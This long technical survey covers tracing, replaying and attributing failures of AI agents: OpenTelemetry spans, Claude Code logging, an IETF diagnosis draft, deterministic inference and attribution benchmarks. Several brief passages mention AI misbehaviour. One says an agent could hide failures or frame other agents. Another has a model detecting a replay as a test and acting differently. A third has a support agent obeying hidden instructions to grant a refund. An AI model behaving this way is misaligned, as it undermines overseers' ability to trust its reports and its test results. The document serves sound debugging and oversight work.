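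The bigger problem in telling model faults from harness faults is that the method can only detect factors that vary between runs. If the harness cuts every tool result at the same length, the cut scores no higher than any other step that happens in every run, such as opening the browser. The model's choices do vary, so they tend to get the blame. An investigator who suspects the harness has to vary it too, for example by running the same tasks on two versions. OpenAI did something similar when it compared user retention across Codex versions and hardware types.

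### Where the older methods fall short

Monitoring tools for ordinary services rely heavily on error codes and response times. *Reading the Agent Stack Trace*, an engineer's essay, describes a case where a tool returned a success code with the content `{"result": null}`, and the model made up a plausible fact from it. The logs of the model, the tool and the harness all looked normal.

An investigator would have to read the content to find this fault, but Dapper doesn't record what services send each other, for privacy reasons. Its average span takes up only 426 bytes. According to *TrajAudit* (2026), coding-agent runs often have between 20 and more than 100 steps, averaging over 5,000 characters each. Tool output often makes up more than 70% of the text, so leaving it out would save most of the space but remove much of the evidence.

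An agent's path is also hard to predict. Dapper groups requests that follow the same path through Google's services, so an unusual request stands out. An agent chooses its next action as it goes, so two good runs may have few steps in common. The trace of the agent that fetched only 100 products would contain a successful request and a normal ending, with nothing to indicate that the agent should have fetched more pages.

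### Richer attributes or new tools?

Many engineers think the existing tools are enough if developers attach better information to each span. *Reading the Agent Stack Trace* calls observability for distributed systems "a solved problem in principle" and recommends putting model, tool and harness records on a single timeline. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* already defines agent operations within an ordinary tracing standard, though the definitions are still in development. Some companies also automate part of the diagnosis for ordinary services. InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026) describes one such system, which ranks possible causes of an incident.

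Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, tested an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux activity. Part of the tools' output was lost before it reached the model, although the largest prompt in 720 runs filled only 5.75% of the context window. The agent's accuracy closely followed the pattern of these losses. Logging the size of the result and the size of the part that entered the prompt on each tool span would have exposed the problem.

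Other researchers want debugging tools built for agents. In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) argue that debugging an agent resembles ordinary debugging but has to deal with the agent's actions rather than low-level code. Their debugger lets a developer pause a coding agent, step through its run, and edit a prompt or tool call before continuing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* proposes building debugging tools on the agent's recorded observations, reasoning and tool calls, because any kind of agent can produce them.

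The two positions are compatible, since a new debugger can read its data from standard traces. Better trace attributes are probably enough when information was lost or changed between components, which covers many harness and serving-stack faults. They help less when the model had everything it needed and still made a bad decision. A good trace can rule out the other components, but the developer still needs to check the meaning of the answer and repeat the run to find out how often the model makes the same mistake.

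## What do agent frameworks and coding agents record today?

Many agent products can export a detailed trace of each run, but by default the trace seldom includes any text. A team investigating its first serious failure may therefore have exact timings and token counts but not the prompt.

### OpenTelemetry's shared vocabulary

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats and names for telemetry, so that one company's viewer can display traces from another company's software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the span for each model call to name the operation, such as `chat`, and the provider. The instrumentation (the code that creates the spans) should also record the requested sampling settings, the stop reason, the token counts and the name of the model that answered. That name can reveal that a different model replaced the one requested,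 although it often just adds a version, as when a request for `gpt-4` returns `gpt-4-0613`. The provider's name is less reliable because many hosts copy OpenAI's API, so a trace may name OpenAI for a model that another company serves.

Each tool call has its own span, `execute_tool`, which has the tool's name and the call's ID and can also include the arguments and result. The result field applies only to successful calls, and a failed call gets a short error category such as `timeout`. The span has no attribute for an exit code or error stream.

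For whole agents, OpenTelemetry defines `create_agent` and `invoke_agent` spans with the agent's name, ID and version. Newer versions add spans for planning and workflows, according to Wang's (2026) *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway company TrueFoundry. Wang points out that these spans appear only if some software creates them. A gateway can create spans for the model calls that pass through it, but tools that run locally need instrumentation in the harness.

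OpenTelemetry advises against recording message content by default, because it is often sensitive and large. Developers who want it can put it on the spans or store it elsewhere and save a reference. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, but as of April 2026 it had not settled on a standard format for the references. It also recommends that any upload code run even for traces that sampling discards, which can preserve the messages from a rare failure.

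When content recording is on, the instrumentation converts messages to OpenTelemetry's own JSON format instead of saving the raw request, and it may shorten them. A message that looks truncated in the trace may therefore have reached the model whole.

The conventions are still in "Development", so names can change. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang found no official release there as of August 21. Older instrumentation is supposed to keep its old names unless the user opts in to the new ones, so that existing dashboards don't break. Claude Code, for example, identifies the provider with `gen_ai.system`, while the April 2026 conventions require `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for only one of these names would miss spans that use the other.

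Token counts can also differ because the conventions specify that the input count should include cached tokens, while Claude Code reports them in separate attributes, as Anthropic's API does.

### A draft standard for diagnosing failures

OpenTelemetry's spans describe the steps of a run but have no field for the cause of a failure. *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) proposes a format that records both. Pei, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, submitted it in July 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is a first draft, not a standard, and expires on January 22, 2027. Pei does not claim that any two systems have exchanged records in this format.

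The draft separates anomaly signals from diagnoses, because "an anomalous event is not necessarily causal." An anomaly record is a warning that software can issue while the agent is still running. It names the detector, the baseline for comparison, a score and a list of suspicious events. A diagnosis record names a responsible actor, a root-cause event and the evidence. It also gives each event in the chain one of four roles:

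- **Root cause:** introduced the decisive defect.
- **Propagation:** carried the defect forward.
- **Exposure:** made the defect visible, for example through a failed test.
- **Terminal:** the point at which the run failed.

In Pei's invented example, a detector flags events 37, 41 and 52 and recommends saving a checkpoint. About 15 minutes later, a diagnosis identifies event 37, by the planning agent, as the root cause. Another agent passed the defect on at event 38, a verifier exposed it at event 143, and the run failed at event 214. Events 41 and 52 were unusual but not part of the causal chain, and event 143 had raised no warning.

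The draft also sets rules for assigning responsibility. An agent that faithfully carries out a bad instruction is not the root cause, and neither is a verifier that finds the error. If several events could each explain the failure, the diagnosis should be the earliest decisive one from which the agent could still have recovered. This rule is close to asking what change would have prevented the failure, so someone who asks which part broke its specification could reach a different verdict from the same record. The format allows only one responsible actor and an optional list of contributors.

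A useful log field labels each piece of evidence as observed, self-reported or derived. Pei classifies a model's explanation of its own decision as self-reported and warns that an agent could hide a failure or frame another agent. With this label, an investigator could separate an agent's claim that the tests passed from the test program's output.

The draft is less useful for distinguishing model faults from harness faults. An actor can be a model, an orchestrator, a tool or the environment, among others, but the serving stack has no separate type. None of the 21 event types covers compaction or truncation. None of the optional failure categories clearly fits a harness that cuts text out of a prompt. The closest is probably "cross-actor state loss", which the draft lists under planning and collaboration. Developers can add their own event types, and a collector must keep types it doesn't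 recognize.

### What coding agents save and export

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes what three coding agents export. VS Code Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's code editor, exports traces, metrics and events. Codex exports structured logs and metrics covering sessions, tool calls and API requests. Claude Code exports similar data, and its traces are still in beta. Copilot omits prompts and tool arguments by default, but turning on the `captureContent` setting makes it record full prompts, tool definitions, arguments and results.

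According to Anthropic, Claude Code also saves each session continuously to a file on the user's computer, from which the user can resume the session. The outside audit of 6,852 sessions used files of this kind. Willison (2025) found that Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default, which an investigator may discover too late. Their format is internal and changes between versions, so an update can break scripts that read them.

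Telemetry export is off by default. Once configured, it sends data to a monitoring system the customer chooses. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists prompt lengths, tool names, durations, token counts and permission decisions among the data exported. Separate settings add the text of prompts, responses and tool calls.

Claude Code's most revealing logging switch saves the body of every API request and response. Its simpler mode cuts each body at 60 KB, or very roughly 15,000 tokens, so a request that fills a 200,000-token window would lose more than 90% of its text. The other mode writes untruncated bodies to files. Both modes remove the model's reasoning, so even an untruncated file isn't an exact copy of the raw request, and its hash may not match the original's. Claude Code logs a separate request body for every attempt, so readers can see whether the harness changed something before a retry.

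These fields would help diagnose the faults that Anthropic found in Claude Code in spring 2026. In current versions, the metadata for each request includes its effort level, so a drop from high to medium would be visible even if the log contained no prompt or response text. The bug that cleared old reasoning on every turn would probably show up as fewer tokens read from the cache. But the instruction to be brief was in the system prompt, so finding it would require the request bodies.

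When Claude Code compacts a conversation, it records the trigger, the duration and the approximate token counts before and after, but not the summary. A developer who saves API bodies can find the summary in a response labeled `compact`. That response may predate the compaction, because Claude Code sometimes prepares a summary in the background before the context window fills and may use it when the user later runs `/compact`. The event for a manual compaction records whether Claude Code reused an earlier summary.

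Permission records show whether a person, a hook (a customer's script that runs at set points in the session) or the configuration approved a call. The label `config` covers project settings, company policy, earlier approvals and tools that are safe by design, and the event doesn't show which one applied. If a hook rewrites a tool's input, the arguments in the decision event can differ from those in the result event. If argument logging is on, an investigator can compare the two to avoid blaming the model for a command that the hook changed.

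Claude Code can also help link the customer's trace to the provider's. When tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's API, it sends a trace ID with each model request and saves the ID that the server returns. Anthropic can use these IDs to find its own record of the call, but the customer still can't read that record. By default, Claude Code doesn't send the trace ID when requests go through another provider or the customer's own proxy.

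The Claude Agent SDK, which developers use to build their own agents, runs Claude Code as a child process and exports the same telemetry. According to Anthropic, if the monitoring system is unreachable, the agent keeps working and drops the data without raising an error in the application. The software sends traces and logs every five seconds by default and loses any unsent data if the process is killed, so the records lost in a sudden crash may be the most important ones.

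| Record | Shared conventions | IETF draft | Claude Code and Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw request | Optional, converted to a common format | Optional reference and hash | Optional, without reasoning |
| Sampled tokens | Count only | Optional count | Count only |
| Reasoning | No access to private reasoning | Optional summary, labeled self-reported | Removed from exported API bodies |
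| Full tool output | Optional, for successful calls | Optional reference and hash | Optional, cut at 60 KB by default |
| Harness configuration | Agent version and request settings; system prompt and tool definitions optional | Optional component versions | Version, effort, hooks and plugins; system prompt in optional API bodies |
| Compaction events | No defined operation as of April 2026 | No defined event | Trigger and sizes; summary in optional API bodies |
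| Resumable state | Conversation ID only | Checkpoint events and IDs | Local session file in Claude Code |
| On by default | Metadata only, once instrumented | Not applicable | Export off; Claude Code's session file on |

### A test failure that the model never saw

In the earlier example, a 5,000-line test run had one failure, on line 2,600, which was missing from the prompt because the harness kept only the first and last hundred lines. At 80 characters a line, the full output is about 100,000 tokens, and the model received about 4,000 of them.

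A trace that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults would show a test command that ran and a model call that ended normally. Copilot's default export would look much the same. The next prompt would be about 4,000 tokens longer, which would look normal to anyone who didn't know how long the full output was.

Claude Code's telemetry is off by default, but its session file might help an investigator. Claude Code can resume from that file, so the file presumably contains at least the shortened test output. If the harness marked where it cut the output, the investigator would know to rerun the tests. Without a mark, the file could look like the record of a short, successful test run.

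Turning on the basic telemetry adds a field called `tool_result_size_bytes`, which Anthropic defines only as the size of the tool result. Suppose Claude Code shortens a result from 400,000 bytes to 16,000. If it measures the size before shortening, the field would be 400,000, and a developer could detect the cut by comparing that number with the growth of the prompt. If it measures afterward, the field would be 16,000, which would match the growth of the prompt and leave the cut hidden. A developer can find out which by running a command whose output has a known length.

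Recording the full text may not settle the matter, because the log has a size limit too. Claude Code's tool-content setting keeps 61,440 characters by default, which is 768 of these lines. Line 2,600 would be missing from the log as well as from the prompt, whether the setting kept the beginning, the end or both. The developer would have to raise the limit beforehand, and Anthropic chose the default to suit monitoring systems that accept at most 64 KB per value.

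If OpenTelemetry's optional content is recorded, an investigator can compare the tool span's result with the messages in the next model span. Copilot's `captureContent` setting adds both, so it should allow the same check. The comparison works only if the instrumentation saves the tool's output before the harness truncates it. The default telemetry described here would not reliably reveal this failure.

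### Gaps in the default records

The biggest gap is that someone has to turn on content capture before a failure to record what happened. Teams have good privacy reasons for leaving it off, but turning it on afterward helps only if the failure happens again, which may take weeks if the fault is rare.

None of the records in the table, including the optional ones, contain sampled token IDs or log-probabilities. A developer who suspects a bug in the parser or the sampling code has to get them from the model server, if the server provides them. Token counts can show that an output reached its token limit, but not whether the model wrote a malformed tool call or the parser corrupted a valid one.

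Neither OpenTelemetry's April 2026 conventions nor the IETF draft has a standard event for when the harness shortens a tool result or drops a message, although the draft does define events for reading and writing memory. An investigator has to infer these cuts by comparing the text before and after, and most products don't save both versions by default. Claude Code does record a compaction event, but other companies' tools may not recognize it.

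Claude Code also records few details of its own crashes. When it catches an unexpected internal error, the exported event contains only the type of error, such as `TypeError`, and sometimes a system code. It never includes the message or the stack trace. A developer who turns on response logging can therefore read the model's bad answer in full but learn very little about a harness error just before it, which makes it easier to blame the model.

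## Can a failed run be replayed to find the cause?

A log is often consistent with more than one explanation of a failure. If an agent repeats an edit it has already made, the harness may have dropped information the model needed, or the model may have overlooked it. Replay, which means running the recorded session again with some parts held fixed, can often show which explanation is correct.

Programmers have long used record-and-replay on ordinary software. They save every input that could vary, such as a clock reading or a network reply, and supply the saved values when they rerun the program so that it behaves the same way. In an agent, the hardest input to reproduce is the model's output. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore records that output and measures how often a replay matches it.

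### Three replays for three questions

A developer can test the harness by feeding it the recorded model outputs and tool results. Only the harness's code runs, so if it loses the same tool call or builds the same faulty prompt again, the fault is in that code or its settings. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every point where an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. The tool reproduced each of six small incidents identically 20 times without calling a model, and recording added only 23 microseconds per call. The incidents used simulated models, so these results are weak evidence of how well the tool would reproduce a production failure. The replay stops with an error if the harness makes more or fewer calls than the recording contains, but it can fail to detect calls made in a different order.

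The developer tests the model by sending it the saved context many times and counting the failures. Repetition is needed because the log of a single failure looks the same whether that failure had a 2% or a 95% chance of happening. A high failure rate doesn't prove that the model is at fault, because a good model will also keep failing if the prompt lacks a fact it needs. A rate near zero suggests that the original failure was bad luck or came from something the replay left out, such as a fault on one server.

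Shah lets the agent continue after each redrawn step and compares the final outcomes. But redrawing a step also redraws every step after it, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome. In one example, a support agent reads a message with hidden instructions, decides to grant a refund and then calls the refund tool. Under this rule the decision is to blame, because the outcome is already settled by the time the agent calls the tool. Shah tested the rule on small artificial models with known answers, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

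To test a causal hypothesis, the developer changes one component and holds the rest fixed. The component could be an action, a tool result, the message history, the model or the code. In one of Chawla and Koul's incidents, a request worth about $1,000 led a trading tool to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Given the model's recorded call, the old tool makes the sale again, but a new version with a spending cap blocks it. A test that also replayed the tool's recorded result couldn't distinguish the two versions, because the tool's code would never run. The replay shows that a cap would have prevented the loss. To find out whether the model or the tool confused dollars with shares, the developer still has to compare the call with the tool's specification.

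### Forty runs from one saved prompt

Suppose a coding agent repeats an earlier edit, and the log shows that the harness had dropped the model's reasoning from previous turns, as Claude Code did in spring 2026. The developer, who has both the raw request and the dropped reasoning, sends the request 20 times as recorded and 20 times with the reasoning restored. Each response counts as a failure if the model's next action is to repeat the edit. No tools have to run, because the developer only reads the proposed action.

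| Prompt | Failures | Successes | Failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 14 | 6 | 70% (48–85%) |
| Reasoning restored | 2 | 18 | 10% (3–30%) |

The failure rate drops by 60 percentage points. The size of the drop is uncertain because there are so few runs. Combining the two intervals in the table by Newcombe's method gives a 95% interval of about 30 to 77 points.

Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven. If the reasoning made no difference, the 16 failures would fall at random among the 40 runs. The probability that 14 or more of them land in one particular group, doubled to cover both groups, is

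$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{20}{14}\binom{20}{2} + \binom{20}{15}\binom{20}{1} + \binom{20}{16}\binom{20}{0}}{\binom{40}{16}} \approx 0.0002,$$

or about once in 4,000 experiments. The result would still be convincing if the developer had tried 20 different changes and this was the best of them. The developer should alternate between the two prompts, because a change on the server between one batch of 20 and the next could produce the same pattern.

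This is strong evidence that restoring the reasoning reduces failures from this prompt, with this model and these settings. If the measured rates are right, at most one in seven failures from the recorded prompt would have happened even with the reasoning present, so the missing reasoning probably caused the original failure. This isn't certain, because 2 of the 20 runs with the reasoning present also failed. All 40 runs used one saved prompt from one session, so they don't measure how many other sessions have the same problem.

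Restoring the reasoning also makes the prompt longer, so the developer needs the same control for length as in delta debugging. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) includes such a placebo control among its proposed tests.

Even with that control, the developer would have shown only which change prevents the failure. The model succeeded in 6 of 20 runs without the reasoning, and a better model might have succeeded in all of them by checking the files first.

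### Telling a repair from a lucky rerun

Agents often get a different result on a second try even when nobody has fixed anything. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 54 successful runs by teams of agents on web tasks three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A rerun can also pass without solving the original problem. One team of agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but couldn't get the weather data. On a rerun it still had no data and guessed 30%, and the grader accepted the answer.

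Luan and colleagues built a tool that supplies the recorded results up to a chosen step and then lets the agents continue live. It reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for rerunning the task from the start. The gain was about 26 percentage points when the replay could reuse at least nine steps, but most replays reused only two or three. The researchers also used the tool to test repairs on 536 failures. Intervening once at a suspicious step, with advice about the suspected problem, repaired 20% of them, compared with 4% for intervening at a random step without that advice. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from choosing a better step and how much from the advice.

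Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract the effect of luck from a repair's score. They restore the exact state before a step, replace the agent's action and let the agent continue five times, then do the same with the original action. If the new action leads to four successes and the original to one, the repair scores 60 percentage points. They kept only failures where the original action succeeded at most once in five tries, and its average success rate was 3.5%. The best of 13 models that proposed repairs scored 51.3 points on the 62 remaining failures. Canale and Soulis point out that an action that rescues a run doesn't have to be at the step where the run first went wrong. They also cite TraceElephant, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, as evidence that reproducible environments improve attribution.

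### Why identical requests get different answers

The same request often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the answer should be the same every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

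The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit, although many engineers had assumed that parallel processors finish in a random order and so add numbers in a random order.

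The order of addition changes with the batch size. GPU code splits long sums into pieces, and it splits them differently for small and large batches to keep the processors busy. Other customers' traffic determines the batch size, so the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities at different times. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, other requests in the batch can also influence which part a token goes through (*DiFR*, 2025). In an agent, one different token can become a different shell command, and from then on the replay and the original run have different histories.

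Batch-invariant computation fixes this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It also slows the server. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the SGLang server. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, so that random sampling can repeat above temperature zero. The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), total throughput fell by 56% when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. Custom GPU code may avoid much of this slowdown, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of its own version as negligible when generating tokens.

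The technique isn't yet reliable on every model. In late November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labeled the feature beta. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang in two configurations each. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave identical scores for every possible next token in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, all four had mismatches. Some came from changes in how the server divided a long prompt into chunks or whether it reused cached work.

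A replay can produce different results from the original run because a live agent builds up its context over many cached calls, while a replay may process the whole history at once. On Llama, one SGLang configuration gave matching results across batch sizes, but matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between tokens generated one at a time and the same tokens processed as a prompt. Qin and colleagues' server, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. On a simulated agent workload, Vosti was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than vLLM or SGLang in normal mode.

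An exact replay also requires the same hardware and software setup. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results from runs that used the same GPU model, software versions, number format and way of splitting the model across GPUs. Customers of a hosted model usually control none of these, and Shah notes that some frontier models may not even accept a temperature setting.

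Exact repetition doesn't always help an investigator. Twenty identical answers from a deterministic server give no more information than one, so the forty-run experiment would need a different seed for each run. A batch-invariant mode could also hide a fault like Claude's compiler bug, which appeared only at certain batch sizes.

### Restoring everything else

The rest of the agent's state can also differ in ways that the usual checks miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. Comparing two restored copies is therefore a poor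 test of a snapshot. Checking only outcomes would also have missed the problem, because the final grade never changed.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the saved code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the 26-run gap came from login tokens with different expiry times. When they ignored the printed output, the gap shrank to 4 runs.

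Even a replay that passes all these checks can go wrong later. One of the 71 agents had logged in 20 times and received the same token every time. Two replays passed, one with a single token and one with 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu then added a logout to each. The logout canceled the token that later steps needed in the single-token replay, but the old token still worked in the other.

### Things that can't be replayed

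Some actions can't be safely repeated. A replay that resumes a live agent might send a second email or issue a second refund. Chawla and Koul recommend pointing destructive tools at a sandbox, and Shah used simulated tools. Simulated tools need responses to return, and the recording has none for requests the agent didn't make in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how to handle such requests. Stopping the replay is often safest, because an invented response could cause a new failure.

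Websites and outside services change too. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia's API answered normally the first time but rejected the request during the replay because it had received too many requests. Credentials expire, and renewing them may give the agent different permissions. An investigator can compare the new response with the saved one to tell whether a failure in the replay is the original one or a new one.

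Providers also retire models, and customers can't resample a closed model once it is retired. A newer model's failure rate is weak evidence of the old one's. Customers can still test the harness and the environment from recorded outputs without calling any model, as Liu and Lu did with runs from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. If the model is a suspected cause, it makes sense to resample it within days of the failure.

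A model might also detect from an old date, a fake web address or an unusually tidy tool result that a replay is a test, and then act more carefully than it did with a real customer. A low failure rate in the replay would then wrongly suggest that the original failure was bad luck. Comparing the failure rates of two versions of the same replay is safer than relying on either rate alone, since both versions look equally artificial, but it doesn't remove the problem. Resampling only the next action from the original prompt gives the model fewer clues, because it received the same prompt in the real session.

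### DoVer: testing a diagnosis by editing the run

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats every diagnosis as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the run. It divides a failed session into trials, starting a new one each time the agents make a new plan. For each trial, a language model names a suspected step and writes a correction to the plan or to an instruction. DoVer tests each correction three times, each time restoring the saved state at that step, inserting the correction and letting the agents continue.

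The researchers mainly used Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator gives instructions to other agents, such as one that browses the web. The tasks came from AssistantBench and GAIA, two benchmarks that require web research. They counted a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents usually followed the correction but made little or no more progress. When the agents often failed to follow the correction, the result was usually inconclusive.

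| Tasks | Trials tested | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

For agents built in another framework, AG2, 49% of the corrected runs on math problems succeeded. Two methods, in which the model criticizes its final answer and tries again, fixed none of the 26 failures across all levels of GAIA.

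One refuted hypothesis concerned a failed run on a question about a Florida train. DoVer attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, and instructed the agent to open it. The agent, which had already opened the file, opened it again and still failed, so the diagnosis was wrong. Other refutations are less certain, because a run with two faults can still fail after someone corrects one of them.

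Success after a correction has a similar weakness. The main comparisons don't include resuming from the same step without a correction, so some successes may have been luck. If each unedited rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding, at least two of three would succeed about 3% of the time. With a 30% chance, that would rise to about 22%. A correction can also help by giving the agents an extra hint, even if the original instruction was reasonable.

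DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, so it can't directly test a fault in the harness's code, but its inconclusive results can point to one. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a research paper. The agent had no tool for jumping to the end, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the link. After the researchers added that tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, DoVer's corrections solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

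## How accurately can a failure be attributed from its logs?

Many failures can't be replayed, and even a replay requires a suspected cause to test, so most diagnoses start with a person or a model reading the log. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often these diagnoses are right by collecting failed runs, having experts label the responsible component and step, and counting how often an automated method agrees. On the most widely used benchmark, the best methods find the exact step about half the time, and much less often when the runs are long.

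### What counts as the right answer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the task formally. Let $\mathcal{T}_{\le t}$ be the run up to step t, let $\mathcal{T}'$ be any way the agents could continue from there, and let Ω be 1 if the completed run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The failure step is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \Omega(\mathcal{T}_{\le t} \oplus \mathcal{T}') = 0 \text{ for every feasible } \mathcal{T}'\,\},$$

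which is the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The responsible component is the one that acted at that step.

Nobody can check every way a run could continue, and an agent that samples its outputs may always have a small chance of recovering. Annotators therefore judge when recovery stopped being realistic, taking each component's role into account. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 10, and a verifier that should catch such errors misses it at step 12. Under this definition the verifier is responsible, because the run was still recoverable until then.

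Other researchers would blame step 10. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, look for the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for the first failure from which the agents never recover. They found a run in an older benchmark where the agents had recovered from the labeled error by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run failed because an agent later invented a file path. A method can therefore lose points for using a slightly different definition of the error than the benchmark does, and scores from benchmarks with different definitions aren't directly comparable.

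### From outputs alone to full logs

That older benchmark, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 labeled failures from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm and average 9 steps, while 58 come from hand-built systems and average 29 steps. The researchers showed a model each log all at once, showed it one step at a time, or repeatedly asked which half contained the error. GPT-4o usually named the right agent a little over half the time and the right step about 13% of the time.

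Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs whose logs include the inputs. Of these runs, 91 come from Magentic-One, 85 from Captain-Agent (which assembles a new team of agents for each task) and 44 from SWE-Agent (a single coding agent).

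To collect the logs, the researchers placed a small program between each system and its model, which copied every request and response without changing the agents' code. For each run, TraceElephant includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and source code. For each step, it includes the name of the component that acted, its full input and output, and the arguments, result and status of any tool call. It does not include rendered prompts or sampled token IDs, so a fault in the serving stack would look like a fault in whichever component was acting.

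Three experienced developers labeled the failures. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then settled their differences by consensus, so some answers that count as wrong probably match a label one of the developers first gave.

The researchers then removed parts of the log to find out which mattered. In one method, GPT-4o received the whole log at once, and in the other it worked as an agent that could open individual steps.

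| Log contents | Whole log: component | Whole log: step | Agent: component | Agent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| Without prompts, tool lists and system design | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| Without each step's input | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

Step accuracy fell most when the logs lacked the agents' inputs. Outputs show the order of events, but not whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it, and which step to blame often depends on that difference.

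Accuracy was only slightly higher with re-execution. The agent proposed up to three suspects, replayed the run to each one, changed the input to steer the component away from the suspected mistake, and observed the next three steps. Average step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, equivalent to 73 correct runs instead of 67. This gain could be due to chance. Component accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. DoVer also tests suspects by editing a run, but it lets the agents continue instead of stopping after three steps.

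Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Delayed symptoms may partly explain this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

TraceElephant only indirectly tests whether a method can attribute a failure to the model or the harness. Its components are mostly agents, such as an orchestrator or a web browser, along with SWE-Agent's planning and tool-use modules. If the correct label is "the browsing agent at step 14", the model may have misread the page, or the browsing code may have dropped a table the model needed. A method that gives this label is scored as correct in either case.

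### How the automated methods work

AgentRx gives the judging model a list of broken rules along with the log. It first writes the rules from the tool definitions, any company policy and the run so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test, which is either code or a question for a model. In one run, a shopping agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx wrote a rule that counted the options in the tool's response, and the count didn't match the agent's. GPT-5 then read the run and the list of violations and chose the step where the run became unrecoverable.

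Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs. On customer-service tasks, exact step accuracy rose from 30% with GPT-5 alone to 43%. It rose from 52% to 62% on a mixture of runs from earlier benchmarks, but only from 33% to 36% on long web tasks. The published scores use the best of several setups for each kind of task. For cloud-service incidents, the best setup used a checklist of failure types without the violations, and adding the violations left accuracy about the same as with GPT-5 alone. The incident runs have a median of only three steps, which makes 80% accuracy on them less impressive.

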